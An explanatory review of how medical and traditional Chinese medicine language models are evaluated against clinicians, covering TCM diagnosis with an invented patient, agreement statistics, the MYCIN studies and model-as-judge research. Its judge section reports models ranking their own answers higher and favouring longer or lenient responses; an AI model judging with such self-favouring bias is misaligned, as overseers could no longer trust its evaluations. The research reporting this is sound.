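# Evaluating Medical and Traditional-Medicine Language Models Against Clinicians' Judgements

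## What is judged: case records, diagnoses and prescriptions

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write new text. A medical language model is any such model used for medical work, whether a general-purpose system such as GPT-5 or one trained further on medical writing. Given a description of a patient, it can write up the case, name a diagnosis and propose a treatment. Researchers evaluate the result by asking clinicians to rate it or by comparing it with what a clinician did for the same patient. Some researchers want to know whether the model works as a competent practitioner would, and others whether it works as one named practitioner would, which is harder to establish.

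The most direct studies come from traditional Chinese medicine (TCM), which treats patients with herbal prescriptions, acupuncture and related methods. According to Xinhua's *AI breathes new life into China's time-honored TCM tradition* (2026), TCM accounted for 20.3% of all medical visits in China in 2025, and TCM institutions had 1.236 million health professionals by the end of that year, nearly 49% more than in 2020. There is plenty of text to train models on. *Large language models linking traditional Chinese medicine knowledge and clinical practice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 92% of China's tertiary (top-tier) TCM hospitals have electronic record systems. An industry report summarised in Xinhua's *AI finds expanding uses in traditional medicine, hurdles remain* (2026) counts 3,030 patents published worldwide since 2000 for AI in traditional medicine, 80.4% of them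 from China. Patents are a poor measure of how many consultations involve a language model, but some do. At a TCM hospital in Zhuhai, a "smart clinic" collects tongue, face and pulse data automatically and uses a large model to assist the doctors.

### One patient, from examination to follow-up

Mrs Wu, an invented patient, is 38 and has adenomyosis, which means the lining of her womb has grown into its muscular wall, and her periods are painful. Her syndromes and herbs are based on *High-intensity focused ultrasound combined with syndrome differentiation-based individualized herbal therapy*, a clinical study in which patients received focused ultrasound, which destroys diseased tissue with heat, and then three months of herbs chosen according to their TCM syndrome.

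The doctor begins with four examinations: looking, listening and smelling, asking, and feeling the pulse. Mrs Wu's tongue has a white, greasy coating. Her voice and breath are unremarkable. She describes a cold pain that eases when she holds a hot-water bottle to her belly, and her pulse feels tight.

Syndrome differentiation, the next step, sorts these signs into a named pattern, or syndrome. Mrs Wu's is cold coagulation. "Cold" here is a category of TCM theory, not a measured temperature. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) note in *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* that "liver-qi stagnation" likewise has no direct biomedical equivalent. The doctor derives a treatment principle from the syndrome, here to warm the channels and disperse cold, and then chooses a formula, a standard combination of herbs, and adapts it to the patient. Mrs Wu gets a modified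 Wenjing decoction of cinnamon twig (10 g), the fungus poria (15 g), ginger (6 g) and Chinese angelica (12 g), boiled in water daily. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Syndrome, Synergy, and Safety*, call this sequence by its Chinese name, *li-fa-fang-yao*, and train models to write it out in full so that a doctor can check each step instead of seeing only a list of herbs.

The visit ends with advice on preparing and taking the medicine, on daily habits, and on when to return. These instructions can be specific. In *Complementary therapy in Chinese medicine for dilated cardiomyopathy with congestive heart failure*, a case report, the patient received fourteen herbs in doses from 10 to 80 g and was told to soak them for an hour, simmer them for 30 minutes and drink 150 mL after breakfast and after dinner for 15 days. Other doctors prescribe ready-made granules, as in *Black hairy tongue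 treated with traditional Chinese medicine*, where the patient took two combined formulas in packets of 4.8 g, three times a day for a week.

A month later Mrs Wu's pain has changed from cold to distending, and her pulse is "wiry". The doctor changes the syndrome diagnosis to qi stagnation (in TCM theory, qi is the vital activity that should flow freely) and switches to a modified Chaihu Shugan powder: bupleurum 12 g, cyperus 10 g, bitter orange 10 g, angelica 12 g. Only the angelica remains from the first prescription. Most follow-up changes are smaller. Chen and colleagues describe a doctor who removes gypsum because the patient's heat has gone and adds white atractylodes because the spleen is still weak. Over nine months, the doctors in *Staged traditional Chinese medicine treatment for suspected pulmonary inflammatory pseudotumor* kept one root at 15 g, doubled the poria from 15 to 30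 g, and dropped a group of herbs after the first phase.

A conventional gynaecologist would take Mrs Wu through a similar sequence.

| TCM step | Nearest step in conventional care for Mrs Wu |
|---|---|
| Four examinations | History, physical examination, ultrasound or MRI scan |
| Syndrome differentiation | Diagnosis of adenomyosis |
| Treatment principle | Aim of treatment: less pain and bleeding |
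| Formula | Choice of a drug or procedure, usually with a guideline in hand |
| Herbs with doses | Dose and schedule of the drug |
| Advice | Side effects to watch for, when to return |
| Change at follow-up | Continue, change the dose, or switch treatment |

Conventional medicine and TCM differ most in their diagnoses. Every woman in the ultrasound study had adenomyosis, yet the doctors divided them among three syndromes. Those with a dark purple tongue and a choppy pulse received five herbs, none of which appears in Mrs Wu's first prescription. Similarly, Liu and colleagues write that a TCM doctor may diagnose chronic gastritis as liver-qi stagnation, spleen deficiency or stomach-yin deficiency and treat it accordingly. A rater who knows only the conventional diagnosis therefore cannot tell which prescription fits. Modern TCM records usually include more than that diagnosis. For *Large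 Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected outpatient cases from 62 hospitals. These contain the patient's complaint and history, the findings of the four examinations, laboratory and imaging results, a TCM and a conventional diagnosis, the prescription, the advice and the follow-up visits.

### Why competent physicians differ

*Lingdan-V2* (Hua, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists the decisions on which two experienced TCM doctors may disagree when they see the same patient: the reading of the syndrome, the treatment strategy, the changes to the formula, the choice of herbs and the doses. Each decision constrains the ones after it, so a small disagreement about the patient's tongue can lead to two prescriptions with little in common.

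Some of these differences are centuries old. *History and Development of TCM Case Report in a Real-World Setting* (Zeng, Qiao and colleagues, 2021) traces distinct schools to four physicians of the Jin and Yuan dynasties. Liu Wansu attributed much disease to heat and treated it by cooling. Zhang Congzheng expelled the causes of illness through sweating, vomiting and purging. Li Dongyuan blamed injury to the spleen and stomach and prescribed warm tonics. Zhu Danxi held that yin, the cooling and moistening side of the body's balance, is always deficient. A modern follower of Li Dongyuan who adds a spleen tonic to Mrs Wu's decoction follows a recognised tradition.

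How much practitioners agree depends a good deal on what they have to decide. In *Analysis of Agreement on Traditional Chinese Medical Diagnostics for Many Practitioners* (Lo, Cheng and colleagues, 2011), ten physicians assessed the tongues of fifteen patients and reached an agreement score of 0.73, where 1 is perfect. In *Interrater Reliability of Chinese Medicine Diagnosis in People with Prediabetes* (Grant, Schnyer and colleagues, 2013), two practitioners gave the same primary diagnosis to 70% of 27 people. *Effects of Diagnostic Errors in Pattern Differentiation and Acupuncture Prescription* used simulated patients and found only slight agreement among six raters on detailed patterns and on acupuncture points. Agreement scores don't show whether raters disagreed because they follow different schools or because they made mistakes. Mistakes seem likely in this last study, because most of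 the six raters identified the detailed patterns no better than chance.

Doctors also change a model's herbal prescriptions after accepting its diagnoses. Liu and colleagues had ten practitioners review treatment plans by DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose model released in January 2025. The practitioners adopted 98% of its conventional diagnoses and 80% of its syndrome differentiations, but only 32% of its medication recommendations unchanged. They modified another 62%.

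Apprentices have long picked up such habits from their masters' case records. Chunyu Yi, a physician of the second century BC, left 25 cases that include his failures. According to *A Trauma Doctor's Practice in Nineteenth-century China*, the case collection was an important genre by the sixteenth century. Doctors or their disciples wrote collections to show off their skill or the merits of a strategy, and learners and seasoned doctors read them to add to their own experience. Followers of Ye Tianshi compiled his cases into a 1764 book that physicians still study. In 1990 three Chinese government bodies ordered urgent measures to preserve the experience of veteran doctors, and *How to protect Chinese medicine prescription more effectively?* describes a plan for one or two "inheritance studios" in each county-level TCM institution by 2025.

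These records are a rich but skewed source for a model. Hu Tingguang, the nineteenth-century trauma doctor, said that he picked cases whose ailments were "dangerous or unusual", so routine cases are missing. Much of what a master knows is also never written down. *An embodied cognition based model of medical experts' tacit knowledge* describes how an acupuncturist builds skill through imitation, reflection and repeated physical practice, and how hard that skill is to put into words.

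### Turning a general-purpose model into a TCM-specialised one

Developers usually build a TCM model by training an existing general-purpose model further. Lingdan-V2, which Hua and colleagues published in October 2026, went through the three standard stages of this training.

Further pretraining trains a model on its original task, predicting the next piece of text, but with TCM material. For Lingdan-V2, the team started from versions of the open model Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). They trained these on 16.62 billion tokens, or fragments of words, of which about 10.4 billion came from patient records. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on questions or cases paired with the desired answers. The team used 7.73 million such examples.

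In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Lingdan-V2 wrote eight prescriptions for each case, and the score depended mainly on herb overlap with the reference, the prescription on file for that case. Overlap is twice the number of shared herbs divided by the total number of herbs in both prescriptions. If the reference were Mrs Wu's first prescription and the model produced her second, the overlap would be 2 × 1 / (4 + 4), or 0.25. On 4,348 real cases of digestive disease, this stage raised the 14-billion-parameter model's herb overlap from 35.1 to 52.8 out of 100. The model's prescriptions became about as long as the doctors', and nearly all of the gain came from listing more of the reference herbs (55.4% of them, up from 27.1%). The share of the model's own herbs that matched stayed near 52%.

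The same team varied the number of physicians whose cases supplied the reference prescriptions. The score improved most during training with one physician, less with five, and still less with ten and twenty. The team attributes this to doctors treating similar patients differently, which gives the model inconsistent targets. That is plausible, but a single doctor may see a narrower range of patients, which would also make the task easier.

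Other developers use preferences instead of a numerical score. Li and colleagues describe experts who rank a model's answers. Chen and colleagues made pairs of prescriptions by adding a forbidden herb to an acceptable one, then trained the model to prefer the original.

Retrieval needs no further training. The system looks up relevant passages in textbooks, guidelines or past cases and gives them to the model along with the question. *TCM-CoT-RAG* adapted five general-purpose models to TCM rheumatology this way without changing their parameters. Many projects stop training at an earlier stage than Lingdan-V2. *BianCang* (2024), for instance, combined further pretraining with fine-tuning. Of the 24 models that Li and colleagues tabulate, all but one have 32 billion parameters or fewer, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-R1.

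### Three standards, and a fourth question

An evaluator still has to decide whom the finished model should resemble. One possible standard is professional convention, meaning what textbooks, official record formats and fixed prohibitions require. China's authorities issued a trial format for TCM records in 1983 and further standards in 1991, 2002 and 2010. The prohibitions include the Eighteen Incompatibilities, a traditional list of herbs that doctors must not combine. Chen and colleagues treat the list as pharmacological fact when they score a prescription, but judging a model only requires that the profession accept it as a rule.

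An evaluator can instead compare the model with typical practising clinicians. Xie and colleagues recruited 60 licensed physicians from 47 hospitals, with an average of 13.5 years of practice, and gave them the same cases as the models. The third option is to compare the model with one named physician whose reasoning and prescribing it is supposed to reproduce.

In Mrs Wu's case, a model could easily meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose the target is a Dr Shen, who belongs to Li Dongyuan's tradition, adds white atractylodes for almost everyone and doubles the usual poria. A model that writes a complete record and prescribes the plain Wenjing decoction follows convention, and may well match what most doctors would do, but it fails to reproduce Dr Shen's practice. A short note with the tongue, the pulse and four herbs may be what a busy clinic produces, but it falls short of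 the official format. Suppose Dr Shen also likes to pair licorice with the seaweed *hai zao*. A model that copies the pairing imitates her faithfully but breaks one of the Eighteen Incompatibilities. Including angelica doesn't show that a model has learned her style, since any textbook version of the prescription would include it.

Studies often mix standards. Xie and colleagues compared models with practising physicians but had five senior experts score all the reports against a common rubric. A model that outscores the physicians in that study comes closer to the experts' idea of good work, and may therefore be less like a typical clinician.

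Judging a prescription is separate from measuring whether Mrs Wu gets better. Her pain may ease because of the ultrasound, the herbs or normal fluctuations in her condition, and it is hard to tell which from a study that does not assign treatments at random, like the one behind her prescriptions. In *Clinically grounded evaluation of large language models for traditional Chinese medicine*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) want evaluators to measure the quality of recommendations, the efficiency of decisions and patient outcomes as separate endpoints. They add that the traditional roles of herbs within a formula (sovereign, minister, assistant and envoy) describe how a prescription is organised but do not establish that it is effective or safe. Similarly, a reference answer from a real record shows which treatment a doctor chose for Mrs Wu, but not how she would have fared on another.

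## How clinicians' ratings are collected and how far they can be trusted

Researchers who want to know whether a treatment other than the recorded one was reasonable have to ask clinicians, as they did long before language models existed. In the 1970s, a team at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics using rules drawn from specialists' experience. Patients' outcomes were a poor measure of its advice. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter about the project, points out that patients with serious infections may die on the best available treatment or recover on the wrong one. The team therefore counted MYCIN as correct when it agreed with experts, even if both turned out to be wrong.

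In each of the first two evaluations, specialists reviewed MYCIN's advice on 15 patients with bacteria in the blood. They knew the advice came from a computer, and they approved about 75% of it both times. The team thought this low for an expert program but had no human score to compare it with. The specialists seemed to hold the program to a stricter standard than they would a human consultant. One objected that it lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is".

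The next evaluation, reported by Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, used ten difficult cases of meningitis that a physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods had picked. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty members, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student each prescribed for all ten patients from the same written summaries. The team added the treatment that each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated the 100 prescriptions without knowing that a program had written any of them. They classed each one as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. The table combines the first two classes.

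| Prescriber | Share of ratings that were favourable |
|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% |
| Infectious-disease fellow | 60% |
| Treatment the patients received | 57.5% |
| Five faculty members, on average | 55.5% |
| Resident | 45% |
| Medical student | 30% |

MYCIN scored highest, though its lead over the best-rated faculty member was two ratings out of 80. Given the human scores, the earlier result of 75% approval seemed higher than most specialists could expect from one another.

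### The steps of a rating study

Studies of language models follow much the same steps, beginning with choosing cases. Yu and colleagues required at least one case each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis, because ten consecutive admissions might have been nearly alike. They expected that routine cases would have led to more agreement.

The source of the cases also matters, because questions that people bring to a product may well suit that product. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 US physicians compared answers from Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool. The 620 main questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, and the company emailed the surveys to the physicians. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 25 percentage points higher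 than its loss rate for these questions, but only 14 points higher for questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 collection of health conversations.

The organisers then fix an output format. Without one, a rater could easily tell a model's answer to Mrs Wu's case, with its headings and bullet points, from Dr Shen's four-line note. A common template removes these clues, but it also removes part of Dr Shen's style. A team that wants to measure both her medicine and her writing needs two separate ratings, one of the prescriptions in a common layout and one of the original text.

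Choosing raters is harder in TCM than in most of medicine because its schools can disagree about treatment. A follower of Li Dongyuan may reject a cooling prescription that a follower of Liu Wansu would have written. Conventional medicine has milder versions of this problem. Critics of MYCIN's early evaluations objected to Stanford raters because prescribing habits differ between regions. Feng and colleagues matched each physician to questions from their own specialty. Raters are also busy, and some of MYCIN's second group took more than a year to return their booklets. Feng's physicians took a median of 127 seconds to compare two answers on five qualities, which is quick for a clinical judgement.

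Raters need a rubric, a written list of what to score and how. Many teams choose the criteria with the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. A coordinator sends proposed criteria to a panel of experts, who rate each one privately. The coordinator returns the group's ratings with anonymous comments, and the experts revise their own ratings in a second round and sometimes a third. A criterion stays if the share of experts who support it reaches a threshold set in advance, often around 75%. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, but it doesn't help if the whole panel belongs to one school, or if everyone supports "appropriate treatment" because each expert reads the phrase differently.

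Even a clear rubric can reward the wrong thing. Yu and colleagues also checked whether each prescription covered the microbe that laboratories eventually found. The hospital's own doctors scored perfectly on this criterion, but they prescribed two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, found a similar weakness in a rubric for difficult published cases. They gave GPT-5 no more than roughly the first 40 words of each case, while a full presentation is about 1,080 words long. The model solved 42% of the cases if the right diagnosis could appear anywhere in a list of ten, but 12% if only its first diagnosis counted.

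The organisers then blind the raters by removing names and shuffling the texts, so that no source always comes first. Raters may still recognise a source by its style. Feng and colleagues displayed all answers identically, but 52% of their physicians had OpenEvidence accounts and may have known its style. The tool's advantage was smaller among physicians without accounts, though it did not disappear. Familiarity may explain the gap, or physicians who already like such answers may be more likely to sign up. Organisers can check whether blinding worked by asking raters afterwards which source they think wrote each text and seeing whether they guess better than chance.

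Raters can contradict themselves. *The Problem of Evaluation* describes a later search for such contradictions in the 800 MYCIN ratings. Fifteen times an evaluator rejected a prescription identical to his own, and 22 times an evaluator gave different ratings to identical prescriptions for the same patient. Most of these contradictions probably arose because the forms displayed doses, which some evaluators apparently considered despite instructions to ignore them when judging the choice of drug, rather than from carelessness. Organisers can check for inconsistent ratings by including a few duplicates among the items to be rated.

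Finally, the team combines the scores, usually by averaging. Suppose five raters assess Dr Shen's pairing of licorice with *hai zao*. Three give it 5 out of 5 because they know it as her habit, and two give it 1 because it breaks the Eighteen Incompatibilities. The average is 3.4, a middling score that reflects none of the raters' opinions. Raters often split like this. For 53 of the 100 MYCIN prescriptions, between three and five of the eight evaluators were favourable, so neither side had a two-thirds majority.

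### Kappa and the intraclass correlation

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items on which two raters give the same answer. This percentage can be high by chance alone. If two raters each accept nine in ten prescriptions at random, they will agree 82% of the time, because they both accept 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both reject 1% (0.1 × 0.1).

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

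Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each category. A kappa of 0 means the raters agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agree. If the two raters above agreed on 91% of prescriptions, their kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.50. For ordered scales such as 1 to 5, a weighted kappa counts a four-point difference as worse than a one-point difference.

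*Interobserver Reliability of Tongue Diagnosis Using Traditional Korean Medicine for Stroke Patients* reports that raters agreed 92% of the time on whether a patient's tongue was bluish purple and 76% of the time on whether it was red. Yet kappa was lower for bluish purple (0.42) than for red (0.51). The kappa formula implies that chance alone would have produced about 86% agreement on bluish purple, presumably because few patients had such a tongue. Some statisticians think kappa is too harsh on rare findings. Gwet's AC1, an alternative that estimates chance agreement differently, is 0.90 for the bluish purple ratings. The percentage, the kappa and the frequency of each category are best read together.

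*Effects of Diagnostic Errors in Pattern Differentiation and Acupuncture Prescription* follows a common convention in which kappas up to 0.20 indicate slight agreement, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and above that almost perfect. People apply these labels loosely. Feng's physicians agreed on about 75% of comparisons, with weighted kappas of 0.23 to 0.38 on four qualities and 0.09 on how easy an answer was to verify. Feng's paper describes agreement on the four qualities as "moderate to high", but it is only fair under this convention.

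For numerical scores, researchers more often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items rated:

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + error variance)

The ICC depends on the items as well as the raters. If the raters' errors have a variance of 1 and the true quality of the case records also has a variance of 1, the ICC is 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.50. If adding some terrible and some excellent records raises the variance in quality to 4, the ICC becomes 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.80, even though the raters' errors are as large as before. A study that includes a medical student's prescriptions will therefore tend to report a higher ICC than one that compares five strong models, even with the same raters. A low ICC may mean only that the texts were about equally good.

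Versions of the ICC differ in whether they count it as an error when one rater is consistently stricter than another. They also differ in whether they measure the reliability of a single rater's scores or of a group's average, which can change the figure a great deal.

### What averaging can and cannot do

Averaging helps because raters' random errors partly cancel. Let r be the reliability of one rater, meaning the share of variation in that rater's scores that reflects real differences. The remaining share, 1 − r, is error. If k raters make independent errors, the error variance of their average shrinks to (1 − r)/k, while the real differences stay the same. The reliability of the average is therefore r / (r + (1 − r)/k), which simplifies to:

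kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.30 and k = 5, this gives 1.5 / 2.2, or 0.68. Two such raters would reach 0.46 and ten would reach 0.81. A panel of five, the number of experts who scored the reports in Xie and colleagues' sixty-physician study, can therefore reach a respectable 0.68 even when its members agree rather poorly with one another. The average may still be good enough to compare two models over many cases, but it would be a mistake to trust any one member's verdict on Mrs Wu's prescription as much.

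The formula fails when raters share an error. If all five prefer long answers, or all studied under the same master, averaging their ratings will not reduce that preference, and their high agreement will make the average look trustworthy. *Effects of Diagnostic Errors* cites earlier statistical work showing that additional raters reduce the number of cases needed, but that this benefit shrinks quickly after five raters. Beyond that point, adding cases usually helps more than adding raters.

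### How often clinicians agree

Agreement among TCM practitioners falls as the question becomes more detailed. The two practitioners in Grant and colleagues' study gave the same primary diagnosis to 70% of their patients with prediabetes, but agreed on the primary and all accompanying diagnoses for only 41%. The six raters in *Effects of Diagnostic Errors* chose one of 73 patterns for each simulated patient, and their kappas were 0.17 and 0.19 in two groups of cases. They could also choose up to eight acupuncture points from a list of 378, and a related statistic of agreement on these was 0.03 and 0.04. They agreed more when the researchers compared only the organ system involved.

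There is less evidence on herbal prescriptions. In *Investigation into the Influence of Physician for Treatment Based on Syndrome Differentiation*, three physicians saw the same patients with insomnia and prescribed according to their own diagnoses. For one patient, the first physician diagnosed kidney deficiency, the second blood stasis with blood failing to nourish the heart, and the third stagnation of qi with blood stasis. The second and third diagnoses both include blood stasis, but a scorer who required identical names would count three different answers. The herbs are likely to differ at least as much.

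Figures from conventional medicine are comparable. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists' concordance was 75% overall and 48% for borderline abnormal cells, and psychiatric field trials that found a kappa of 0.28 for major depression despite formal diagnostic criteria. Pairs of MYCIN evaluators, all published specialists in meningitis, agreed 59% of the time on whether a prescription was acceptable. The evaluators accepted 53.5% of prescriptions overall, so chance would produce about 50% agreement, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.18. That is close to the figure for TCM patterns, though choosing one pattern from 73 is a different task from accepting or rejecting a prescription.

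Researchers can look for the causes of disagreement in HealthBench, which contains 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a model's response met a written criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the items. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute only 2.4% of the variation in judgements to differences between physicians and 15.8% to differences between criteria. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case or random. Similarly, in the MYCIN data, evaluators with similar overall leniency did not agree with each other any more than the rest did. Adjusting scores for strict and lenient raters will therefore do little to remove this kind of disagreement.

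Better case descriptions might reduce some of the disagreement between raters. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a HealthBench question lacked context or used ambiguous wording, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Both kinds of uncertainty together left most of the variation unexplained, but a team that wants its raters to agree about Mrs Wu should at least include her pulse in the case description.

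### The limits of a single reference answer

Disagreement between practitioners affects any score that compares a model with one reference answer. If one of Grant's two practitioners had supplied the reference diagnoses, the other would have scored 70%, or 41% if the accompanying diagnoses counted too. A model with the same score would do as well as a second practitioner, and the answers marked wrong might include many diagnoses that a third practitioner would endorse.

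A model can agree with doctors more often than they agree with each other just by choosing the most popular answer, so higher agreement doesn't show that it is better than a doctor. Suppose 60% of doctors would warm Mrs Wu's channels and 40% would move her qi. Two doctors picked at random agree 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model that always recommends warming agrees with a random doctor 60% of the time, even if it has no more information about her than the doctors do.

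Such splits also occur outside TCM. The ten MYCIN prescribers produced an average of 4.2 different treatments per case, even after the analysts merged those that differed trivially. A scorer who used any one prescriber's answer as the reference would have marked most of the others wrong. The specialists who judged the treatments could accept several, because the rating form had a category for acceptable alternatives. Researchers can do the same for Mrs Wu by collecting prescriptions from several doctors, or by asking raters whether a prescription is reasonable instead of whether it matches. Neither approach suits a study of a target physician, where only Dr Shen's choice counts. It is more useful there to measure how consistently she prescribes for the same case.

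### Can a model judge replace the clinicians?

To save clinicians' time, many teams now use a model judge, a language model that scores another model's output. A fair test is whether the judge agrees with clinicians as well as clinicians agree with each other. GPT-4.1 passed this test in HealthBench. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, its agreement with physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, the same range as agreement among the physicians. However, it only had to decide whether a response met one written criterion.

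Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) compared ratings from a jury of three models with clinicians' ratings of 56 texts as part of *MedHELM*, a set of 35 medical tests. The jury's intraclass correlation (ICC) with the clinicians was 0.47, against 0.43 for the clinicians with each other. This is weak evidence for their conclusion that the jury could stand in for clinicians, because the 95% confidence interval for the jury's ICC runs from 0.10 to 0.69. The jury agreed with clinicians less than they agreed with each other on clinical notes (0.31 against 0.46), but more on answers to medical questions (0.63 against 0.52). BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity to a reference text, scored 0.44 overall without making any clinical judgement.

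Model judges do best at checking facts. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), a ten-model jury decided whether particular facts appeared in clinical summaries. Its kappa with the majority vote of seven physicians was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. No individual model did nearly as well, so part of that advantage comes from combining ten verdicts.

In a broader comparison in September 2026, Buckley and colleagues collected physicians' scores from seven earlier studies and had three leading models score the same answers using the same rubrics.

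| Task | Physicians with each other | Best model judge with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency department cases | 88% | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Virtual teaching cases | 77% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Difficult published diagnoses | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Management decisions | 95% | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

The figures in the right-hand column are flattering because they come from the best judge for each task, chosen after the results were known. On the landmark cases, the other two models agreed with physicians only 28% to 30% of the time. No model was consistently strict or lenient. Claude gave the difficult published diagnoses an average of 71%, compared with 88% from physicians, but scored the emergency cases higher than physicians did. Without physicians' scores, a team could not know which judge to use or whether its scores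 were too high or too low.

The same researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, as a judge, using between two and 46 physician-scored cases per task. It matched or exceeded the physicians' agreement on three of the five tasks. A judge trained this way learns the preferences of one panel, including any leniency. Buckley and colleagues see this as an opportunity, since a team could retrain the judge on scores from specialists or local physicians. The same approach could be extended to raters from a particular TCM school.

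Model judges do worse on open comparisons of whole answers. Feng and colleagues gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 the same comparisons as their physicians. The models generally agreed with the physicians on the best of the four systems but not on the order of the rest. On a scale from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (the same order), the average correlation with the physicians was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5. Combining the three gave −0.07, so using several judges does not guarantee better agreement. These correlations are based on rankings of only four systems, so swapping one pair changes them considerably.

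Model judges can also be too lenient. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) used 50 items to test whether responses showed appropriate uncertainty when a question left out important facts. All four model judges passed more responses than the stricter of two clinicians. In 16 of their 17 disagreements, GPT-5.5 was more lenient than the human reference. Errors in this direction are worrying in medicine, although the sample was small and the analysis exploratory.

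The wider literature is similarly mixed. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reviewed 134 studies, only a minority of which reported comparable figures. LLM judges' agreement with experts ranged from 66% to 96% in 13 studies, and kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in ten. The choice of human standard can matter as much as the choice of judge. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51%.

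Some favourable results are correlations, which can be high even when the scores themselves differ. In *Beyond the Individual* (2026), physicians' and a judge's scores for clinical intake notes correlated at 0.66 to 0.86 on one dataset. This shows that the two put the notes in a similar order, but a judge that scored every note two points too high could still reach a correlation of 1. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) used an intraclass correlation coefficient that counts such differences as error, and found 0.77 for the clinical coherence of generated case reports, though from only 30 pairs of ratings.

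*AI Consilium* (2026) cites two studies less favourable to model judges. In one, ratings by more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of model judges on the same real cases. In the other, the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. *AI Consilium* recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion, which seems right, given how much results vary with the task. Judging how well a model imitates a named physician is also difficult. Model judges disagreed with the physicians' own disciples about Med-Shicheng, a model trained for such imitation.

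### Self-preference and length

A model used as a judge may favour its own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer Feng's 620 questions and then rank all eight answers to each. Because a model that ranks its own answer first might have written the best one, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank that answer received from the other seven. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at nearly three places.

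Those rankings were blind. When the researchers repeated the exercise on 200 of the questions with each answer's author named, the gap narrowed slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15, so hiding names offers little protection. The models probably respond to something in the text, such as familiar phrasing or organisation. Removing the rubric made no real difference either. Ansari and colleagues had not completed their blinded physician review, so it remains unclear whether clinicians would agree with a judge or with its rivals.

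Buckley and colleagues, by contrast, found no systematic self-preference in their three judges, but they tested older models on different tasks. They also used rubric scores, and Ansari's data suggest that self-preference can barely affect scores yet still decide which model ranks first. On a five-point scale, Claude Opus 5 scored its own answers only 0.02 points higher than the other judges did, but it ranked them almost a full place higher. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers lower than the other judges did, presumably because it scores all answers harshly, but it ranked them above 94% of competing answers.

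Length also has a strong effect on rankings. In the same experiment, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after the researchers allowed for the question, the judge and the model that wrote it. Longer answers may deserve the higher rank if they contain more useful information. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study outside medicine, separated the effect of length from that of useful information by padding answers with filler. On a scale where positive values mean a preference for the longer version, Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter text at −0.12.

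Physicians' ratings can also favour longer answers. In Feng's study, GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons and came last for accuracy. In comparisons where a system's answer was the longer one, every system, including GPT-5.5, won more often than it lost on accuracy and completeness. Neither clinicians nor most model judges can be relied on to rate a terse writer like Dr Shen fairly unless the organisers compare texts of similar length.

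## Sixteen models and sixty physicians on the same outpatient cases

In September 2026, Xie and colleagues published a study comparing 16 models with 60 practising TCM physicians on real outpatient cases. The leading general-purpose models scored well above the physicians, while three of the four TCM-specialised models scored far below them. Two problems affect the study: physicians may favour longer answers when judging, and hiding an author's name does not hide their style.

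### How the comparison worked

The cases came from a library of 349 that 75 physicians contributed from visits between 2018 and 2023. The team chose 60 that it considered representative. They cover adults aged 26 to 83 and twelve groups of disease, but the mix of diseases differs from the library's. Thyroid disease makes up 3% of the library and 15% of the selection, which includes none of the library's 29 cases of musculoskeletal pain or 27 neurological, psychiatric or sleep cases. None of the 60 had been published, so the models are unlikely to have been trained on them.

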